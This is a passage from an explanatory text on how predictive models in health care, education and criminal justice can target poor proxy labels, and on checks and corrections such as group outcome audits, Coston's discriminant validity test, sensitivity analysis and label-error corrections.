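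*Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger project, in which a team trained a family of models called Comet on 115 billion events from 118 million patients whose hospitals use Epic's software. Predictions of recorded events improved steadily as the models and the training data grew. On most of 78 tasks, the largest model matched or beat models the team had trained for that task alone. For readmission within 30 days, its AUC was 0.77, compared with 0.72 for the best of those models.

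By the equation above, these gains bring a model closer to P(Y = 1 | x), but not necessarily closer to the truth. Waxler and colleagues acknowledge that Epic's data may not include all the care patients get and that diagnosis codes do not always reflect what happened. To limit the gaps, they included only patients with enough recorded health care use. This makes the histories more complete but leaves out people who rarely see a doctor, whose illnesses the records are most likely to miss. The team did not check whether the models were calibrated within particular groups of patients.

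For many diseases of the liver, pancreas and joints, the largest Comet model flagged more than a quarter of patients weeks before their diagnosis. The researchers say they cannot tell whether it detected the disease early or picked up on tests that doctors had already begun to order. The first Epic sepsis model had looked better than it was because it picked up on such tests.

Filtering out suspicious records is unlikely to solve the problem. *Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records* (2026) notes that a search for statistically unusual records misses those that fit a consistently biased pattern. If doctors underdiagnose a whole group, that group's records will look normal.

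Other researchers want models to represent the patient's condition separately from the records. *Medical world models* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews attempts to estimate a hidden patient state and simulate how it changes with treatment. The hidden state can represent Y*, but developers still have to infer it from incomplete observations. *Medical world models in healthcare* (2026) warns that such a model must distinguish a stable patient from one whose condition has changed without anyone measuring it.

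Next-event models have the practical advantage that a hospital can use the same model to predict costs, diagnoses and laboratory results, then compare the patients it would select based on each prediction. The hospital still has to decide which of these outcomes is closest to what it wants to know.

### Where the gap comes from

The equation with a and b describes errors in recording an outcome, but not how earlier decisions shape it. Guerdan and colleagues' causal framework includes both, in a diagram whose arrows run from the available information to a decision and from the decision to Y and Y*. The framework covers measurement error and four sources of bias that arise only when decisions affect the outcome.

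The cardiac arrest forecasts have all four problems. Ending life support changes the outcome (an intervention effect) and hides whether the patient would have recovered (selective labels). Doctors end it more often for some kinds of patients, so those patients are underrepresented among the known outcomes (selection bias). Doctors also base the decision partly on signs of a patient's prospects that are missing from the database (confounding).

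Knee grades and essay marks are simpler because a radiologist's reading does not change the knee and a mark does not change the essay, so the main concern is measurement error. Information that only a person has can even help in these cases, since an examiner may notice something the software cannot measure. But when decisions affect outcomes, such information makes it hard to learn from past records what would have happened under a different decision.

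Research on how people use predictions has mostly avoided these complications. Guerdan and colleagues reviewed 72 experiments on decisions made with the help of a model. In 66 of them, the researchers assumed that the label was the true outcome, that people and models had the same information, and that decisions did not affect outcomes. In one of these, participants estimated how many jellybeans were in a picture. Findings from such a task may not carry over to a hospital, where a doctor who ignores a score may be right to distrust the label it predicts.

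Labels can also be sorted by how they were produced. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, a set of recommendations on documenting health data, distinguishes expert judgements, proxy variables such as cost, instrument readings and labels from other algorithms, and warns that all of them can be biased. These categories help describe a dataset, but labels in the same category, such as the proxies cost and graduation, can fail for different reasons.

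The table sorts the cases by the main source of the gap, although several have more than one. The cost algorithm, for instance, also used risk in place of benefit, which is a problem even if a and b are both 0.

| Main source of the gap | Cases | How the label departs from what users want to know | One result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to care | Health care costs, recorded diagnoses | People who get less care have lower bills and fewer diagnoses than others who are equally ill | At the threshold for automatic enrolment, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than White patients with the same score |
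| Treatment decisions | Sepsis alerts, cardiac arrest forecasts, nH Predict | Doctors or insurers help determine the outcome, or whether anyone can observe it | The first Epic model had an AUC of 0.47 on predictions made before treatment began |
| Expert judgement | Knee X-rays, essay marks | The label repeats what experts overlook or overrate | Radiologists' grades accounted for 9% of the racial gap in knee pain, and a network trained on reported pain for 43% |
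| Narrow outcome | On-time graduation in Nevada, first-year college grades | The outcome covers only part of what matters | About 60% of pupils at the lowest level in English did not count as at risk |
| Short time horizon | Correct answers during practice | Success today may not last | Students who practised problems in mixed order solved fewer at first but did far better a week later |
| Risk in place of benefit | Dropout warnings, reminders about student aid, the Camden programme | The label concerns what will happen, not how much help would change it | Reminding the half of students least likely to apply achieved less than a third of the gain from reminding everyone |

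## How to check whether a target measures the construct

A team cannot tell a good target from a bad one using only features and labels, because very different rates of label error can produce the same records. The team also needs, for example, a definition of the construct, other outcomes for the same people, or an assumption about how often the label is wrong. The table lists five checks in the order a team could run them.

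| Check | What it needs | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define the construct and look for other causes of the label | People who know the work, and a few dozen cases | Ways in which the label can be wrong | How often it is wrong |
| Compare other outcomes between groups at equal scores | Scores, group membership and at least one more outcome | Groups whose need the label understates | Errors that affect all groups equally |
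| Train on other targets | Several possible labels for the same people | How many decisions depend on the choice | Which label is best |
| Test whether the score predicts something it should not | Acceptable outcomes and an unacceptable one | Evidence against one kind of failure | That the target is valid |
| Vary the assumed label error | Predictions, labels and a plausible error rate | How much error would overturn a conclusion | How much error there is |

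### Define the construct and list other causes of the label

*Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021), a guide for health care organisations, separates an algorithm's "ideal target" from its "actual target", which correspond to the construct and the label. Even the label can take some work to find. In the guide's main example, a manager describes a tool as a "risk engine" that predicts risk, and only the developer's promotional materials show that it predicts the next year's health care costs.

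The guide recommends defining the construct by asking which decision the score informs. For example, if staff use the score to enrol patients in a programme of extra help, the construct is the need for care that the programme can address. The table gives four more examples from the guide.

| Use | Construct | What the tool predicts or measures | Why they may differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency triage | A condition that needs immediate attention | A nurse's rating of urgency and the resources the patient will probably use | Use of resources varies with race and insurance among equally urgent cases |
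| Deciding where patients go after hospital | Inability to live at home without help | Physical mobility and daily activities | Poor mobility has a larger effect on people with little income |
| Scheduling appointments | Choosing not to attend | Any missed appointment | Some patients face more obstacles to attending |
| Preventing disease | Start of a new disease | A diagnosis code on an insurance claim | Coding depends on the doctor, the hospital's billing and the patient's insurance |

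Li and colleagues criticised researchers for calling distances between texts "creativity". They recommend that researchers write down what a construct includes and excludes, and list unrelated things that could affect the measure, such as a text's length or style. Researchers then collect examples that experts agree are high, low or borderline, and run the measure on them. Independent experts judge whether the ranking is plausible and which cues seem to drive it.

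A hospital could adapt this procedure to its readmission label. Nurses might choose ten discharged patients who clearly needed follow-up care, ten who clearly did not and ten borderline cases. If three of the first ten were never readmitted, the team can read those patients' notes to find out why. The team may discover causes of error that nobody had considered, though it cannot estimate how common such errors are from thirty hand-picked cases.

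It helps to ask how someone could get the label without the need, or have the need without getting the label. Someone might get the label because of a booked operation, while someone with the need might not get it because they live far away, die at home or go to another hospital. If earlier decisions affected the outcome, the team can also use the sources of bias in Guerdan and colleagues' framework as a checklist, asking whether treatment changed the outcome, whose outcomes are missing, and what staff knew that isn't in the database.

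For each cause, the team should also note whom it affects most, because these are the groups to compare in the next check.

### Compare other outcomes at equal scores

The *Playbook* treats an algorithm as biased if people from different groups have the same score but different needs. To check for this, an analyst sorts people into bands by score and plots each group's average outcome in each band, with confidence intervals.

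The first plot uses the label itself as the outcome. A gap between the groups means the model predicts the label badly for at least one of them, perhaps because the training data included too few of its members. Obermeyer and colleagues give the example of pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen from the light that skin absorbs. The devices are less accurate for Black patients, probably because the developers used data mostly from White patients.

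If there is no gap, the analyst replaces the label with another measure of the construct and plots the groups again. The audit of the cost algorithm did this and found that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. Suppose the hospital with the readmission model sends nurses to 200 rural and 200 city patients with nearly equal scores. The nurses find that 60 per cent of the rural patients and 45 per cent of the city patients need follow-up care. The gap is 15 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval about 5 to 25), so the score understates rural patients' need relative to city patients'. With only 50 patients in each group, the interval would run from about −4 to 34, and the hospital could not rule out chance.

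The outcome used to check a target, and the errors compared, should suit the decision. At a large academic medical centre, Obermeyer and colleagues studied the rules that most US emergency departments use to decide which patients to see first. Emergency doctors and nurses listed the conditions they would not want to miss, and the team translated these into diagnoses, laboratory results and other recorded outcomes. The rules caught these conditions much better in White patients than in Black patients. The team focused on missed cases because a first assessment costs little, while a delay can be dangerous. In a programme with few places, giving one to someone who does not need it also matters, because it takes the place from somebody else.

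The *Playbook* recommends using as many outcomes as possible, since each has its own errors. For example, staff measure blood pressure in much the same way for every patient who comes to the clinic, but they miss people who don't come. But several outcomes can miss the same people if they all depend on clinic visits.

One organisation described in the guide wanted to find diabetic patients with high blood sugar, but many patients had no recent test. Treating untested patients as healthy would have missed sick patients who rarely see a doctor. The organisation trained a model on tested patients, applied it to everyone and planned to send home testing kits to untested patients with high predicted risk. Training only on tested patients is the weakness that ended the celiac disease project, but here the kits would provide results from untested patients. Also sending kits to some randomly chosen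 patients would show how many cases the model misses among those it scores as low risk.

Analysts also need to know who belongs to which group. An organisation that does not record race can estimate it from surnames and addresses. These estimates work better for comparing groups than for classifying individuals.

The audit's main limitation is that it only compares groups. If pupils of every background can graduate without reading well, an audit of a graduation forecast may find no reading gap between groups at the same score, but the forecast will still overlook many poor readers. Plotting reading results against the score for all pupils together would show that many pupils with a low predicted risk have poor reading results.

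Obermeyer and colleagues say that in their work with dozens of organisations, badly chosen labels caused bias far more often than unrepresentative data did. They give no counts, and organisations that ask for help with bias may not be typical.

### Train on other targets and compare who is selected

If several labels seem reasonable, a team can train a model on each with the same features and compare the people each model selects. Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues (2023) did this in *Multi-Target Multiplicity*, using artificial patient records released by the cost audit's researchers. They trained models to predict total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions, and selected the 3 per cent of patients with the highest predictions from each.

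As in the original experiment with three labels, the choice of label changed the selected groups' shares of costs and conditions by less than 5 percentage points, but changed the share of Black patients by more than 10 points.

Watson-Daniels and colleagues also considered combined scores of the form

Ŷ = α₁Ŷ₁ + α₂Ŷ₂ + α₃Ŷ₃

where the Ŷₖ are the three predictions on a common scale and the weights αₖ are zero or more and add up to 1. A patient's selection depends on the target if some weights put the patient in the selected group and others do not. This was true of nearly 5 per cent of patients.

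Two models can select different people even if they predict the same label, so this figure needs a comparison. The researchers looked at models that predicted a single label almost as well as the best one. Switching between these models could change the selection decision for slightly more than 2 per cent of patients when the label was total costs, and slightly more than 1 per cent when it was chronic conditions. The choice of target thus seems to matter more than the choice among good models for one target. The size of the difference is uncertain because the paper cites a formula that divides by the number of selected patients for single labels and one that divides by all patients for combined scores.

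When the researchers selected the top 10 per cent of patients instead, more than half of the patients selected were the same whatever the weights. A hospital can be more confident about helping these patients, since it would choose them under any target it considers reasonable.

Comparing lists cannot show which target is best. The researchers searched for the weights that would select the most Black patients, and found 0.05 for total costs and 0.95 for chronic conditions. A hospital could use this method to choose among targets it already accepts, but the result is not evidence that the chosen score measures need better. To test this, the hospital could ask doctors to review patients who appear on only one list, without telling them which list. If the doctors find much more need among patients chosen by predicted illness than among those chosen by predicted cost, this supports illness as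 the target.

### Test whether the score predicts something it should not

A score can be related to the intended construct and still be a better measure of something else. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) presents a statistical test for this problem. The analyst chooses one or more permissible proxies, which are reasonable stand-ins for the construct, and an impermissible proxy, which the model should not predict. For a tool meant to detect depression, a later diagnosis of depression could be a permissible proxy and chronic pain the impermissible one, because the two conditions may need different treatment.

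If a depression score predicts chronic pain as well as it predicts depression, its accuracy for depression is not good evidence that it measures depression. This test resembles the use of a placebo in a drug trial. If patients who take the placebo improve as much as those who take the drug, the drug group's improvement is not good evidence that the drug works.

The test applies to a model whose scores lie between 0 and 1. It requires yes-or-no data on every proxy for the same people, but no data on the construct itself. A model can pass even if it predicts an impermissible proxy to some extent, since that proxy may be related to the construct, but it must predict the permissible proxies better.

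The analyst first recalibrates the score s separately for each outcome on a set of people kept aside for this purpose:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(As + B))

A and B differ for each outcome. Without this step, a model trained to predict an outcome that half of people have would look bad at predicting one that 93 per cent have, even if its scores contained a lot of information about the second outcome.

The analyst then uses new people to calculate a loss L, which measures how wrong each recalibrated prediction was. One option is the log loss, −ln q, where q is the probability that the prediction gave to what actually happened. A prediction of 0.9 has a loss of 0.11 if the outcome occurs and 2.30 if it does not. The squared error is another option. If Ỹ is the impermissible proxy and Y₁, Y₂ and so on are the permissible ones, the two hypotheses are

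H₀: E[L(Ỹ)] ≤ E[L(Yⱼ)] for at least one j

H₁: E[L(Ỹ)] > E[L(Yⱼ)] for every j

The null hypothesis, H₀, is that the model predicts the impermissible proxy at least as well as it predicts one of the permissible proxies. The model passes if the data provide enough evidence to reject H₀.

If there is one permissible proxy, the analyst subtracts its loss from the impermissible proxy's loss for each person, then uses a Wilcoxon signed-rank test to check whether the differences tend to be positive. If there are several permissible proxies, the analyst ranks all the losses within each person, from smallest (rank 1) to largest. The analyst then repeatedly shuffles each person's losses among the outcomes to estimate what average ranks would arise by chance. The model passes if the impermissible proxy's average rank is higher than chance would plausibly produce. This version is slightly weaker than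 H₁ suggests, because the impermissible proxy can have a high average rank without having a higher loss than every permissible proxy.

If a team tests several models or several impermissible proxies, one of them may pass by luck. Coston therefore uses Holm's correction, which makes each test stricter as the number of tests grows.

#### What it means to fail

The test limits the chance that a model passes when H₀ is true, usually to 5 per cent, but it does not limit the chance that a good model fails, so failing is inconclusive. Suppose that 80 of 100 models are good, meaning that they predict the permissible proxies better, but the samples are so small that only half of these 80 pass. Then 40 good models and about 19 of the 20 bad ones would fail, so most of the models that failed would be good.

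If a model fails the test, Coston recommends first collecting more data and repeating the test on the same model. If the model still fails, the team should reconsider the target and the purpose of the prediction. Changing the proxies or the model until something passes would make the result meaningless.

#### Law school admissions

Coston applied the test to records from the Law School Admission Council. A logistic regression used applicants' admissions test scores and undergraduate grades to predict whether their first-year law school grades would be above the median. The permissible proxies were first-year grades, cumulative grades and passing the bar exam. Gender and race were impermissible, with race recorded only as white or non-white.

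| Outcome | Role in the test | AUC of the score |
|---|---|---|
| First-year grades | Permissible | 0.63 |
| Cumulative grades | Permissible | 0.65 |
| Passing the bar exam | Permissible | 0.76 |
| Gender | Impermissible | 0.50 |
| Race | Impermissible | 0.89 |

The model passed the test for gender. Of the four outcomes ranked, gender had the largest loss for 45.7 per cent of people and the smallest for 2.4 per cent. The model did not pass for race, so the test did not establish discriminant validity there. Race had the smallest loss for 91 per cent of people, and the P value was close to 1.

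A second model, trained with a standard fairness method to hide race, also failed the test for race. Its scores correlated less with race (0.10) than with any of the permissible proxies (0.14 to 0.21), so an analyst who looked only at correlations might have approved it. Both models would have passed the test without recalibration.

But the failures may partly reflect how many people in the data were white. Because 93 per cent were white, a model without any information about individual applicants can give each one a 0.93 probability of being white and have an average log loss of only 0.25. When predicting whether an applicant's grades will be above the median, such a model can only give each one a probability of about 0.5, for a loss of 0.69. Recalibration adjusts the predictions to how common each outcome is, but an outcome that is the same for most people remains easier to predict.

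An additional test in the paper supports this explanation. With high family income as the impermissible proxy, the model failed again, although its AUC for income was just 0.54. The loss was smaller for income than for grades for 92 per cent of people. Because only about 8 per cent of applicants had high family income, the model could achieve this by predicting "not high income" for nearly everyone. The AUC of 0.89 for race is still a reason for concern, because AUC does not depend on how common an outcome is.

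The same problem can let a bad model pass. Suppose half of a hospital's patients are women and 5 per cent have a certain disease. A score identifies patients' sex correctly nine times in ten but contains no information about the disease. After recalibration, the average log loss is 0.33 for sex and 0.20 for the disease, so the model would pass a test that uses sex as the impermissible proxy. An analyst could reduce this problem by dividing each average loss by the loss from predicting the outcome's overall frequency for everyone.

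#### Predicting new arrests

Coston also tested COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. The permissible proxy was a new arrest within two years, and the impermissible ones were being under 25 and being Black. The score did not pass for age, so the test could not establish that the score measures more than youth. For race, the P value was 0.0255, just above the corrected limit of 0.025, but the paper's appendix reports a clear pass, so this result is uncertain.

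A clear pass would not have made the score valid, because it would have shown only that the score predicts arrests better than it predicts race. Arrests are a poor measure of crime because they depend partly on policing, and the data leave out defendants whom courts kept in jail. Anyone using the test must therefore assume that the permissible proxies reflect the construct better than the impermissible one does, because the test cannot check this.

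### Find out how much label error would overturn a conclusion

If a team knows that its label contains errors but has no better outcome to compare it with, it can still calculate how many errors it would take to change a conclusion. This is called sensitivity analysis.

Suppose a hospital's model misses 20 per cent of the recorded cases of a disease among rural patients and 25 per cent among city patients, so the hospital concludes that the model works better for rural patients. Out of 1,000 rural patients, 100 have a recorded diagnosis, and the model flags 80 of them. Now suppose another 20 rural patients have the disease but no diagnosis.

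| How many of the 20 undiagnosed patients the model flagged | Cases missed | All cases | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 | 20 | 120 | 17% |
| 16, the same proportion as for diagnosed patients | 24 | 120 | 20% |
| None | 40 | 120 | 33% |

If u patients are undiagnosed, the true share of missed cases lies between 20/(100 + u) and (20 + u)/(100 + u). The upper limit exceeds 25 per cent once u reaches seven. Wrong labels for seven in 1,000 rural patients could therefore overturn the conclusion, even if all the city labels were right.

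Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, derived limits of this kind and applied them to COMPAS. They supposed that 12 per cent of white defendants had reoffended without being arrested, which would make the reoffending rates of Black and white defendants equal. Under most assumptions about whether these hidden offenders had high or low scores, the gaps in error rates between the groups were larger than the recorded ones. For simplicity, they assumed no false arrests and complete records for Black defendants, and they acknowledged that both assumptions are implausible.

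Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, built software that calculates such limits for many fairness measures. The software can also account for people missing from the data and for an organisation's own actions that affect the outcome, such as a bank charging some customers higher interest, which makes them less likely to repay their loans.

They applied it to 14 datasets that fairness researchers often use, and found that small errors could make many fairness measures uninformative. In one example, they trained a model to have similar error rates across groups. If up to 5 per cent of the labels were wrong and up to 5 per cent of the population was missing from the data, the gap in error rates could be as large as mathematically possible. Comparing the share of each group that a model selects was more robust, because this comparison does not use the labels.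 But equal selection rates do not show that the model selects the people with the greatest need.

These limits describe the worst case, which may be very unlikely. Further assumptions narrow the range. In the table, if the model flags undiagnosed patients as often as diagnosed ones, the share of missed cases stays at 20 per cent, however many undiagnosed patients there are. Fawkes and colleagues prove this for labels that miss cases but never include false ones. The assumption that the model flags both groups equally often would often be wrong in a hospital, because patients who rarely see a doctor may have fewer diagnoses and lower scores. The researchers warn that unrealistic assumptions can create a false sense of security, and recommend starting with as few as possible.

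Sensitivity analysis shows how many wrong labels would overturn a conclusion, but a team needs an outside estimate of how many labels are actually wrong, such as a review of a random sample of records or a published figure for undiagnosed disease. If outside studies suggest 20 errors in 1,000, the team should not rely on a conclusion that seven would overturn, but it can be much more confident in one that would take 200 to overturn.

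### Every check relies on another imperfect measure

An audit of a cost label may use diagnoses, which depend on access to care. Coston's test requires permissible proxies, and a sensitivity analysis requires an estimate of label error. A sceptic could object that each check only replaces one doubtful measure with another. If the team had a better measure of the construct for everyone, it could use that measure as the label.

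A measure can be too expensive to collect for 100,000 patients but affordable for 400, as with the nurses' visits. Cronbach and Meehl argued that no single comparison has to settle whether a measure is valid, because evidence accumulates across many comparisons.

A new result adds more evidence if its errors have different causes from those of earlier results. If recorded diagnoses, blood pressure readings and nurses' home visits all indicate that rural patients are sicker than their scores suggest, the label is probably wrong. Billing practices could distort the diagnoses but not the blood pressure readings, and missed clinic visits could affect both of these but not the home visits. Three billing codes that agree would provide much weaker evidence, because the same billing practices could distort all three.

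Disagreement between measures is useful too. If diagnoses show no gap but home visits do, the team can check whether rural patients have fewer appointments at which a doctor could diagnose them. If they do, that would explain the disagreement and show which measure to trust for these patients.

It is easier to show that a label is wrong than that it is right, because one careful comparison can reveal a serious gap between the label and the construct even after five other checks have found none. The amount of evidence needed depends on the decision. A hospital might accept a rough measure of need when choosing which patients to call, but it would need far stronger evidence before using a forecast to decide whether to end life support.

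More evidence cannot settle a disagreement about what the construct should be, such as the dispute in Nevada over which pupils need extra money. Obermeyer and colleagues describe the ideal target as an expression of an organisation's values. Writing down a definition at least reveals such a disagreement before anyone trains a model.

### Legal duties

Courts objected to poor proxies long before machine learning. The *Playbook* cites *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), in which the US Supreme Court ruled against a prison system that set a minimum height and weight for job applicants. The system used size as a proxy for strength instead of testing strength, which discriminated against women.

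Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to state their assumptions about what their data "are supposed to measure and represent" and to examine the data for possible biases. High-risk uses include deciding school admissions, evaluating what students have learned and prioritising emergency patients. The article does not prescribe a particular test of whether the assumptions are true. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

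A 2024 US rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act covers tools that support decisions about patient care. Since 1 May 2025, it has required health care providers and insurers that receive federal funds to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them. In *Tennessee v. Kennedy* (2025), a federal court in Mississippi struck down the rule's extension to gender identity but left the duties concerning race, age and disability in place.

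The cost algorithm used age and sex as features, so a tool like it could fall under these duties. But a hospital that examined only the inputs would not find the problem with the label.

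## Replacing, correcting or abandoning a target

The simplest remedy for a bad target is to train on a better outcome that the records already contain. For example, the manufacturer of the cost algorithm added predicted health to its label, which reduced the measured bias by 84 per cent. Similarly, researchers trained a network on patients' pain instead of radiologists' grades. But many teams have no such outcome, or have it for only a few people.

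### Combining several outcomes

If several outcomes each capture part of a construct, a team can combine them into an index. Watson-Daniels and colleagues distinguish two methods. The team can train one model to predict a weighted sum of the outcomes, or it can train a model for each outcome and take a weighted sum of the predictions. With ordinary linear regression, both methods give the same scores. The second method lets a hospital change the weights without retraining and, if cost is one of the outcomes, still use the cost predictions for its budget.

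Suppose a hospital has one place left in a programme and three candidates for it. The hospital has put its predictions of their illness and cost on a common scale from 0 to 1.

| Patient | Predicted illness | Predicted cost | Index with 20% weight on illness | Index with 50% | Index with 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.60 | **0.78** |
| B | 0.40 | 0.90 | **0.80** | 0.65 | 0.50 |
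| C | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.66 | **0.68** | 0.69 |

Which patient gets the place depends on the weights. Better predictions would not show which weights to use, because the weights express how much the hospital cares about illness compared with cost.

Equal weights are a value judgement too, and their effect depends on how the outcomes are scaled. Suppose the hospital divides each outcome by its standard deviation, which is 2 for chronic conditions and $10,000 for costs. One extra condition then counts as much as an extra $5,000 in costs. If a few very expensive patients raise the standard deviation of costs to $20,000 the next year, a condition counts as much as $10,000, even though the hospital still weights the two outcomes equally.

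Watson-Daniels and colleagues mention the Allegheny Housing Assessment, an index that helps decide which homeless people get housing first. It adds up a person's chances of three events within 12 months: inpatient mental health treatment, a jail booking, and four or more emergency visits. Someone whose only risk is a 40 per cent chance of a jail booking therefore ranks the same as someone whose only risk is a 40 per cent chance of inpatient mental health treatment.

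Combining several measures into an index can reduce errors that affect only one of them, but no set of weights can remove an error that all the measures share.

### Correcting a model with a small set of better labels

If nurses can assess only 400 of a hospital's 100,000 patients, a model trained on those assessments would be unreliable, while one trained on everyone's readmissions would repeat the errors in that label. *Predicting with Proxies* (Bastani, 2018) combines both kinds of data and calls the scarce, trusted labels "gold" data.

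The method assumes that the proxy and the true outcome depend on the features in almost the same way. If β holds the coefficients of a linear model, one for each feature, then

β_gold = β_proxy + δ

where δ is zero for most features. The first step estimates β_proxy from the plentiful labels. The second step uses the n gold cases to find the β that minimises

(1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − xᵢβ)² + λ Σ |βⱼ − β̂_proxy,ⱼ|

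The first term rewards fitting the gold labels, and the second penalises every departure from the proxy model. This penalty leaves most coefficients unchanged and changes the few where the gold data give strong evidence of a difference. In the hospital, each hour of travel might lower the predicted chance of readmission by 5 percentage points, while the nurses find that it raises need by 3. The second step would move that coefficient most of the way from −5 to +3 and keep the coefficients for age and past admissions the same.

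Bastani found such a pattern in data from the travel site Expedia, where clicks on hotels are a plentiful proxy for bookings. The models for clicks and bookings were very similar except in how they used price, because people look at expensive hotels that they do not book. In medical records, Bastani used the method to adapt a diabetes model from a large hospital to a small one. Some of the differences between hospitals arose because staff at some recorded obesity more often than staff at others did for patients of similar weight.

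Data scientists often average the two models instead, or train one model on all the data with extra weight on the gold cases. Bastani proved that neither approach can improve on the better of the two separate models by more than a constant factor. If δ has few non-zero entries, the two-step method can reach the same accuracy with exponentially fewer gold labels, relative to the number of features.

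The method depends heavily on its assumption about δ. In simulations with 1,000 proxy cases, 150 gold cases and 100 features, when few features differed, it did almost as well as a model given δ in advance. When all differed, it was only slightly better than weighting the gold cases more heavily. Poor access to care might affect nearly every feature in a medical record, and the method would then gain little. Any flaw in the gold labels also carries over into its predictions. If the nurses assess only patients who answer the telephone, the correction may be wrong for everyone else.

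*Transfer Learning for High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (Li, Cai and Li, 2022) extended the approach to several proxy datasets, with safeguards against those too different from the target data to help.

### Labels that language models extract from clinical notes

Language models offer a cheaper way to get better labels. They can extract information from doctors' notes, which often contain facts that billing codes omit. For example, a doctor may note that a patient cannot manage alone at home, even though no code records it.

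*Large Language Models for More Efficient Reporting of Hospital Quality Measures* (Boussina et al., 2024) describes a test in which a language model applied the SEP-1 sepsis measure to 100 patient records that trained staff had already reviewed. The model agreed with the staff in 90 cases. Experts examined the ten disagreements and found that the staff had been wrong in four. Agreement with the staff therefore understated the model's accuracy, although both could have made the same mistakes in some of the 90 cases where they agreed.

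*Ensuring Reliability of Curated EHR-Derived Data* (Estevez, Singh and colleagues, 2025) is a proposal from the cancer data company Flatiron Health. It recommends that developers compare each extracted variable with expert reviewers' answers, search for impossible results such as a treatment that precedes the diagnosis, and test whether a full analysis gives the same result with extracted data as with human-reviewed data. It also recommends comparing accuracy between groups of patients to detect label bias.

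A small random sample of reviewed records can also correct an overall figure. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) shows how to do this with valid confidence intervals, even if the model is poor. Suppose a language model reads 20,000 notes and finds that 12 per cent of patients need follow-up care. In a random sample of 400 patients, the model finds need in 12.5 per cent, while nurses who visit them find it in 16 per cent. The corrected estimate is 12 + (16 − 12.5), or 15.5 per cent. This corrects the average but does not identify which patients the model misclassified.

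All these checks except the nurses' visits compare the model's output with the written record. If a doctor never asked how a patient was coping, even a perfect reading of the note will not reveal the patient's need.

### Correcting for known error rates

If a team knows how often its label is wrong, it can correct the model without any new labels. By the equation for label error given earlier, a true risk q produces a recorded rate p = a + (1 − a − b)q, where a is the false-positive rate and b the false-negative rate. Solving for the true risk gives

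q = (p − a) / (1 − a − b)

In the earlier example, this turns the score of 0.47 back into the true risk of 0.6.

The team can instead build the correction into training. Let ℓ(f, 1) be the penalty for predicting f when the true outcome is 1, and ℓ(f, 0) the penalty when it is 0. A method that Natarajan and colleagues published in 2013 replaces them with

ℓ̃(f, 1) = [(1 − a) ℓ(f, 1) − b ℓ(f, 0)] / (1 − a − b)

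ℓ̃(f, 0) = [(1 − b) ℓ(f, 0) − a ℓ(f, 1)] / (1 − a − b)

Suppose there are no false positives and doctors miss 40 per cent of cases. Out of ten sick patients, six have a positive label and four have a negative one. After the correction, each positive label counts as 1.67 sick patients minus 0.67 healthy ones, and each negative label counts as one healthy patient. The six positive labels add up to ten sick patients minus four healthy ones, and adding the four negative labels leaves ten sick patients. On average, the model therefore trains as if all ten labels had been right.

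#### When treatment changes the error rates

If treatment affects how often the label is wrong, treated and untreated people need separate error rates. In *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (2023), Guerdan, Coston and colleagues re-analysed cost as a label for medical need. The false-positive rate was 0.37 for patients outside the care programme and 0.64 for enrolled patients. The false-negative rates were 0.39 and 0.13, respectively. Closer supervision probably led to more bills for enrolled patients, whether or not they were very ill. But patients did not join at random, so part of the difference may come from who enrolled.

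Guerdan and colleagues' method trains a separate model for each treatment option, using only people who received that option and the proxy's error rates for that option. It also reweights these people to resemble the whole population, as the standard correction for selective labels does. Both methods require that everyone had some chance of receiving each option. The records must also contain everything that affected both the decision and the outcome, and the proxy's error rates must be the same for everyone who received the same treatment. Guerdan and colleagues acknowledge that this last assumption can be unreasonable, including for the cost label, whose errors differ by race.

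#### When the error rates are wrong

Teams rarely know a and b, so they must estimate them from what Guerdan and colleagues call anchors. If some patients certainly do not have the disease, the lowest score in the data equals a. If some certainly have it, the highest score equals 1 − b. A published estimate of how common the disease really is can replace either anchor.

A correction for label errors will itself be wrong if its anchor is false, for example if it assumes that somebody is certain to fall ill when nobody is. Guerdan and colleagues used data on 12,994 people from a 2008 lottery for public health insurance in Oregon, and deliberately changed some of the recorded diagnoses. The lowest predicted risk of a new chronic condition was almost 0, but the highest was only about 0.85 without insurance and 0.81 with it. A team that assumed somebody was certain to fall ill would infer from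 a highest score of 0.85 that the label missed 15 per cent of cases, even if it missed none. Estimates of the insurance's effect were poor whenever the method relied on this anchor, but good when it used the lowest score and the known frequency of the condition instead.

Guerdan and colleagues also tested the method on synthetic data in which both anchors were true. The table shows the percentage of outcomes without treatment that models predicted correctly after training on 60,000 records.

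| False-positive and false-negative rates | Label errors ignored | Corrected with the true rates | Corrected with estimated rates | Trained on the true outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0.4 | 51.4 | 73.7 | 69.1 | 77.1 |
| 0.1 and 0.3 | 68.2 | 73.4 | 66.0 | 77.1 |
| 0.2 and 0.2 | 75.1 | 72.5 | 66.6 | 77.0 |
| 0.3 and 0.1 | 67.8 | 74.3 | 68.4 | 76.8 |
| 0.4 and 0 | 61.9 | 75.0 | 64.6 | 76.9 |

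In two of the five rows, correcting with estimated error rates was worse than ignoring the errors. When both error rates were 0.2, ignoring the errors was better even than correcting with the true rates, because equal error rates in both directions do not move anyone across the 50 per cent line between predicting "yes" and "no".

The less accurate the label, the more the correction magnifies errors in the score. For the enrolled patients, 1 − a − b is 0.23, so an error of 0.05 in the score becomes an error of about 0.22 in the corrected risk.

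### When a short-term outcome can replace a long-term one

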